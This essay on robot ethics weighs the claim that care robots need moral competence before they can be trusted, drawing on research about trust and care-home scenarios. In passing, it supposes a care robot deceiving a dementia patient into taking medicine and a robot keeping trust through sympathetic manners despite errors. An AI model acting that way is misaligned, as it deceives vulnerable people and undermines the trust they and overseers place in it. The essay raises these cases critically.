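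It is less clear how general the difference is. An earlier study by Takanori Komatsu found that people's judgments of wrongness didn't depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later compared Americans and Japanese directly in two experiments and found that they blamed robots in parallel ways. In Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), *Who's to Blame?*, blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human or machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context.

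Studies closer to a robot's ordinary work also give mixed results. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to forcibly medicate a patient but rejected the same decision by a machine. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. In another study, two drunk people had caused an emergency at sea that endangered them and an innocent person. People condemned a robot for saving the drunk pair but accepted whatever choice a human lifeguard made. They thus gave the robot less freedom than the human to save the larger number, the reverse of the 2015 result.

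Designers do not yet have a general rule for converting human norms into robot norms. For care robots, the most important result is the one on forced medication, which suggests that a robot can learn a genuine norm from good people and still do wrong by following it. A robot that watches experienced nurses may correctly learn when they override a patient's refusal, without learning that people wouldn't let a robot do the same. Designers who ask residents what a carer should do therefore also need to ask what a robot should do.

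## The argument that moral competence must come before trust

Suppose the manager of the residential home has to decide whether the robot may bring Mrs Ellis her tablets with no carer in the room. The robot has never dropped anything or bumped into anyone, but Malle and Scheutz would ask for more than that. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz hold that machines in social roles need "some level of moral competence" to ensure safety, acceptance and justified trust. They make the case across several papers, and it goes roughly like this:

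1. Social robots will meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. Norms apply in those situations, and breaking them harms people.
3. Only a robot with moral competence will reliably respect the norms there.
4. People are justified in trusting a social robot only if it will reliably respect the norms.
5. Therefore people are not justified in trusting a social robot until it has moral competence.

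The argument's conclusion is about justified trust. People can trust a robot for poor reasons, such as its pleasant voice, but their trust is justified only if they have good grounds to expect the robot to behave as they hope.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give the most thorough criticism in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agent" for a robot that reasons morally without human input at the time, and they quote Scheutz as an advocate of such robots. Poulsen, Byford and six colleagues (2019) reply individually in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, and often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend building such robots for some purposes but not others.

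### Situations nobody foresaw

Scheutz calls the world "open" because people, objects and events that no designer anticipated keep turning up. Designers also can't imagine every use that people will find for a robot. A robot that learns while in use can adapt, but its designers have even less control over what it does.

He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In another example, a worker tries to dash past a warehouse robot, which detects him, stops suddenly and trips him. Both robots have safety features, and in the warehouse the safety feature causes the accident. These examples show that designers miss things, but they are weaker evidence that robots need morals, since a weight sensor would have prevented the cat's injury.

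Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where robots work. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because AlphaGo can only play Go. Robbins later called a stricter version of this idea "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone the way a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might.

Formosa and Ryan reply that many robots are useful only because they work where people are. A self-driving car confined to special zones would be easier to design, but everyone elsewhere would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. People or animals could also enter these zones.

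The home could enclose some of its tasks. For example, a locked dispenser can release Mrs Ellis's tablets at eight without any knowledge of social norms. But a robot that carries them to her room may find her asleep, in tears or with a visitor. The home can avoid such surprises only by giving up much of what it wanted the robot to do.

### Whether every machine would need morals

Malle and colleagues argue that no human community can exist without norms, so robots that enter a community must follow its norms. Scheutz and Malle add that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. This can happen, for example, when a decision affects several people and circumstances change so that every option harms someone. Choosing which of two residents gets lunch first is easy unless one has low blood sugar and the other is about to leave for the hospital.

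Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this reasoning applies to too many machines, since almost any machine can hurt somebody. If harm includes leaking personal data, then internet-connected televisions, fridges and alarm clocks would all need moral reasoning, a conclusion they call untenable. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used where lives are at stake, but a human operator makes the decisions.

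Formosa and Ryan agree that a simple machine such as a toaster only has to be safe, but they deny that this is true of every machine that could hurt someone. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, offers a way to tell the two kinds of machine apart. If a task takes moral judgment when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgment to the machine. Corti isn't a counterexample, because it only supports the operator. By Fossa's test, a robot has a moral role if it decides by itself whether to keep urging Mrs Ellis to eat, but not if it just tells a carer that she hasn't touched her breakfast.

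The second premise also overstates the harm. A robot could break many of the "silly rules" described earlier without hurting anyone, for example by greeting people in the wrong order. People might find it rude and stop using it, but opening their letters or ignoring a refusal would be much worse. How much competence a robot needs should therefore depend on which norms it could break and what would happen if it did.

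### Whether safety is enough

Engineers usually deal with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as the sensor in a lift door or the guard on a lawnmower. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently. They argue that we should call a robot built to prevent harm "safe", because calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

Fossa answers with the example of a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgment. A robot feeds her without hurting her. One day she decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. This is plainly objectionable, even though the robot has done nothing unsafe.

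Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety may not be enough:

- **Doing nothing allows harm.** A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either.
- **One person's safety competes with another's.** A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- **Safety conflicts with something else that matters.** A patient may refuse her tablets, and she has a right to.

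Even then, they think the robot needs moral judgment only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. They concede much to the critics here, since a carer in the home is often only a minute away. But the robot still has to recognise when to call the carer, and it won't call anyone if it doesn't recognise that Mrs Ellis is refusing her tablets. In the painkiller case, calling didn't help because the connection to the supervisor was down.

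Another of Poulsen's co-authors, Alejandro Rosas, raises a harder problem for the third premise, although he supports moral machines in the long run. He thinks the healthcare robots of 2019 could manage without moral reasoning. Their programmers would work out the ethics and write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and the robot would only have to establish the facts. The SLEEC rules described earlier work in much the same way. A cash machine pays out the right sum without having a concept of honesty. If a robot built this way performs reliably, a resident has little reason to care how it does so.

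This is convincing as long as the rules cover what happens. In other situations, a good record is much weaker evidence, because whatever produced it may not work there. The robot in room 12 with the word filter, for example, had a perfect record on its first day. Malle and Scheutz, who also judge a robot mainly by its actions, want good performance to extend to cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

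Rosas expects robots to need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely. Language models have brought that point much closer, because residents can now ask a robot about almost anything. Rosas also thinks a care robot might need some moral reasoning earlier, if it has to make patients feel cared for.

Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which safety comes first and the robot makes moral choices only within set limits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that stops for obstacles. It respects an impatient user's independence by letting her take over the steering and speed, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. The compromise works well for the wheelchair, but it would be wrong for Fossa's patient if the designers counted feeding her as a matter of safety, because the robot would then override her every time.

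Scheutz calls moral competence "the only way" to minimise the harm robots do, short of banning them. That is too strong, because enclosing the robot, writing good rules or keeping a carer within call is often enough. These objections don't apply to the narrower claim that a robot needs moral competence for the unforeseen situations it has to handle alone.

### What people trust when they trust a robot

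Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that "trust" is the right word. We feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but only disappointed when a kettle does, so perhaps we merely rely on machines. They also ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the process of development. Formosa and Ryan see no difficulty in trusting all three. They point out that people already blame robots, and so can presumably feel let down by them.

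Moral competence may make a robot harder to predict. A robot that lets Mrs Ellis sleep after a bad night is more considerate than one that wakes her at eight every morning, but her daughter can no longer be sure when Mrs Ellis will have had her tablets. Formosa and Ryan accept that more autonomous systems can be less predictable in new circumstances. They also mention a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. The deception might be well meant, but it would hardly make the robot more trustworthy.

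Erica Neely, another co-author, observes that we trust people because of what they do most of the time, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. But we usually have years of experience with the people we trust most. A new robot has no such history, and a software update could make its past behavior a poor guide to its future behavior.

The roboticist Alan Winfield is the most sceptical of the eight about trust. He says nobody will know whether moral machines increase public trust until there are proper field trials. He suggests that a care robot should answer a resident's questions, such as "what would you do if I fell down?" If it then behaves as she expects, she may trust it, though he doubts that her trust would depend much on its ethics. His suggestion would help most where a robot's answers match its conduct, which language models can't yet guarantee.

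The fourth premise also treats trust as all or nothing, but the manager may have excellent grounds for trusting the robot with lunch trays and none for trusting it with residents' secrets. She needs to establish whether it will respect the norms that matter for the job she is giving it.

### Two kinds of trust

Malle and his colleague Daniel Ullman define trust in a way that allows for this. The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) quotes their definition, in which one person accepts vulnerability because they expect certain characteristics in another's future actions. These include performance characteristics, such as ability and reliability, and moral ones, such as honesty, integrity and benevolence.

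*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) turns an earlier form of the idea into a questionnaire. People rate how well each of 16 words or phrases describes a robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Eight of them, such as "predictable" and "skilled", measure performance trust, which this version calls capacity trust. The other eight measure moral trust, with four about being ethical (such as "has integrity") and four about being sincere (such as "candid"). People can also tick "Does Not Fit" for an item, which excludes it from the score.

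Suppose Mrs Ellis gives the robot 6 for every performance item. She gives it 3, 4, 4 and 5 for the ethical items, and ticks "Does Not Fit" for all four sincere items because she thinks a machine can't be sincere. Her performance trust is 6 and her moral trust is 16/4 = 4. If those four items had counted as zeros, her moral trust would have been 16/8 = 2, and she would have seemed to distrust the robot when she only thought the items didn't apply.

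Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, summarise the evidence for a second version of the MDMT, which has five dimensions and adds benevolence, but acknowledge that it needs further validation. According to the HRI Scale Database, their paper meets only 3 of 13 guidelines for documenting a scale, although many of the details are in Ullman's dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) cautions that the measure may not work as well when people deal with an actual robot, because the original validation used sentences describing a robot's behaviour.

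An experiment with a small humanoid robot gives some evidence that moral trust can fall separately from trust in a robot's performance. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), people filled in a questionnaire measuring both kinds of trust before and after the robot did something meant to damage their trust. Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants, so performance trust could easily have fallen too without the test detecting it.

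Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only how trustworthy the robot seems. To find out whether Mrs Ellis's rating of 4 is justified, somebody has to compare it with what the robot does.

### Whether trust follows competence

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what a robot can do. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) explains that people who trust a useful robot too little leave it unused, while those who trust it too much misuse it.

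Performance does affect trust, as Chi and Malle's studies of teachers found. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes increased it. Unfortunately, factors other than performance also affect trust.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search a yard with a robotic dog for cubes that would help them crack a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog. It found the right cubes for half the students and mostly failed for the other half. In each half, some students had an attentive dog, which followed them, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. For the rest, the dog waited at a distance and ignored them.

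The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and before they answered each one, the dog stood next to the answer it had chosen. It was wrong on five of the harder puzzles. Students who had worked with the incompetent, inattentive dog were less likely to copy its wrong answers. Those whose dog had been incompetent but attentive copied them about as often as students whose dog had been competent. Ratings on a trust questionnaire showed the same pattern. In interviews, 68% of students with the incompetent but attentive dog expressed high trust, compared with 30% of those with the incompetent, inattentive dog. One student said the dog "made me feel that I could count on it".

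The difference in copying was only just significant (p = 0.05), and each group had only about 20 students. The questionnaire result is much stronger. The students' trust is more surprising because they had heard beforehand that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes. Manor and colleagues think attentiveness could be a useful way to preserve people's trust while a robot learns. But a care home manager might worry that a robot could keep a resident's trust by listening sympathetically, even after bringing her the wrong tablets.

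Something similar may happen with moral competence. In their 2015 hypothesis, Malle and Scheutz predicted that if a robot appeared to have norms and one other component of moral competence, people would treat it as a moral agent by giving it some rights and obligations and blaming it. They expected people to trust a robot more readily as a security monitor, which only has to spot violations, than as a decision-maker.

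Being treated as a moral agent is different from being trusted, since we also blame people we don't trust. But if the hypothesis is right, a robot that knows the norms and talks about them well could pass for a moral agent while making bad decisions. Language models make such a robot easy to build.

This is the best version of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint about the word "moral". Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines themselves, agree that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them. Rosas thinks a care robot may imitate feelings without deceiving anyone, provided it really follows the principles behind those feelings. His condition is reasonable, but a resident can't check whether the robot meets it.

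If people will trust a robot before it is competent, then whoever puts it in the home has to wait until it is. This supports Malle and Scheutz's conclusion, though it also makes "some level" of moral competence risky if the level is low. A robot that has learned to apologise gracefully but not yet to choose well may get more trust than one that can do neither. Designers could reduce the danger by having the robot state its limits plainly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites evidence that transparency can prevent both excessive and insufficient trust.

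### Evidence before the robot starts work

Even if a robot is morally competent, the manager isn't justified in trusting it unless she has evidence of that competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest that people could trust the process that produced the robot if standards and certificates gave them enough information about that process. Winfield wants tougher verification for moral machines than for other robots, and more oversight once they are in use. The Andersons would let people examine the robot's ethical principle and the clear cases, agreed on by ethicists, from which it learned the principle. That is a sensible start, but a robot can get all the clear cases right and still fail on Mrs Ellis's refusal.

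The obvious next step is to test the robot on new cases, but this takes a surprising number of them. A robot that seriously violated a norm in 1% of cases would still complete 300 independent trials without a violation about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean run of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But at a rate just below 1%, a robot that makes 200 relevant decisions a day would still average nearly two serious violations daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

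Current models are far from achieving a clean run of that length. Even the leading ones failed more than one in ten of LUDIUS's New Year episodes, although a failed episode needn't involve a serious violation. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what will happen in the home, but according to the first premise, some situations there will be unlike anything the testers thought of. Varying the test cases, as Haas and colleagues recommend, helps with this problem.

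No test before deployment could therefore amount to proof. Homes have the same problem with human carers, so they check references and supervise new staff. The robot could likewise begin with a carer in the room and take on tasks alone as its record grows. After a major software update, it should probably return to supervised work for a while.

### A delivery robot, a care robot and a child's companion

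Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's position is strongest for a robot that delivers parcels. Such a robot needs some norms, such as not blocking a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, but its designers can foresee most of them, and a remote operator can take over if it gets stuck. It does not need to judge or advise anybody. Tests on real pavements would cover most of what matters, perhaps with an added rule that the robot calls for help if it finds someone lying in its path. Poulsen would also keep surgical robots safe without having them make moral decisions, because making one during an operation could interfere with the surgery and injure the patient.

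A care robot is likely to meet all three cases where Formosa and Ryan think safety may not be enough. It has to notice a refusal, weigh it, know when to fetch someone and explain its actions afterwards. Malle suggests that it may be unethical to deploy a care robot that doesn't know basic social norms and can't follow them. The best evidence of its competence would come from supervised work in the home itself, because certification elsewhere couldn't cover norms like the one about the chair by the window.

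Companion robots for children pose an even harder problem. An adult can ask whether her trust in a robot is justified, but Formosa and Ryan note that young children can't tell pretended emotions from real ones. They also worry that children may form attachments to robots that make it harder to bond with people, and they recommend parental supervision or limits on use. Scheutz mentions a doll that cries so realistically that the toddler playing with it cries too. Greater warmth in such a robot could easily make matters worse.

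It is also hard to limit what a companion robot has to deal with, because children tell their toys all sorts of things. Suppose a girl tells the robot that an adult is hurting her and makes it promise to keep the secret. A robot that had learned only to keep promises would do serious harm. Before parents leave a child alone with a companion robot, somebody should have tested it on cases like this, and the parents should know whom it would tell.

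### What standards and law require

Existing rules mostly concern safety. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014 and covers hazards such as collisions and unstable movement. It also covers wrong decisions by the robot, but only to keep them from creating an unacceptable risk of harm. A robot could meet the standard and still violate Mrs Ellis's privacy by reading her letters aloud in the common room.

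The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, comes a little closer. One of its ergonomics requirements applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures and movement, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. This overlaps with what Malle and Scheutz call moral communication. But the regulation doesn't require makers to show that a robot can learn the norms of the place where it will work, or that it will follow those norms when they conflict with its task.

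Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted regulators to do the opposite and impose a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim they have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in 2019 that the only such robots were a handful of laboratory prototypes. A ban based on makers' claims would be easy to evade now, because a robot with a language model can discuss right and wrong with Mrs Ellis even if its maker never mentions ethics.
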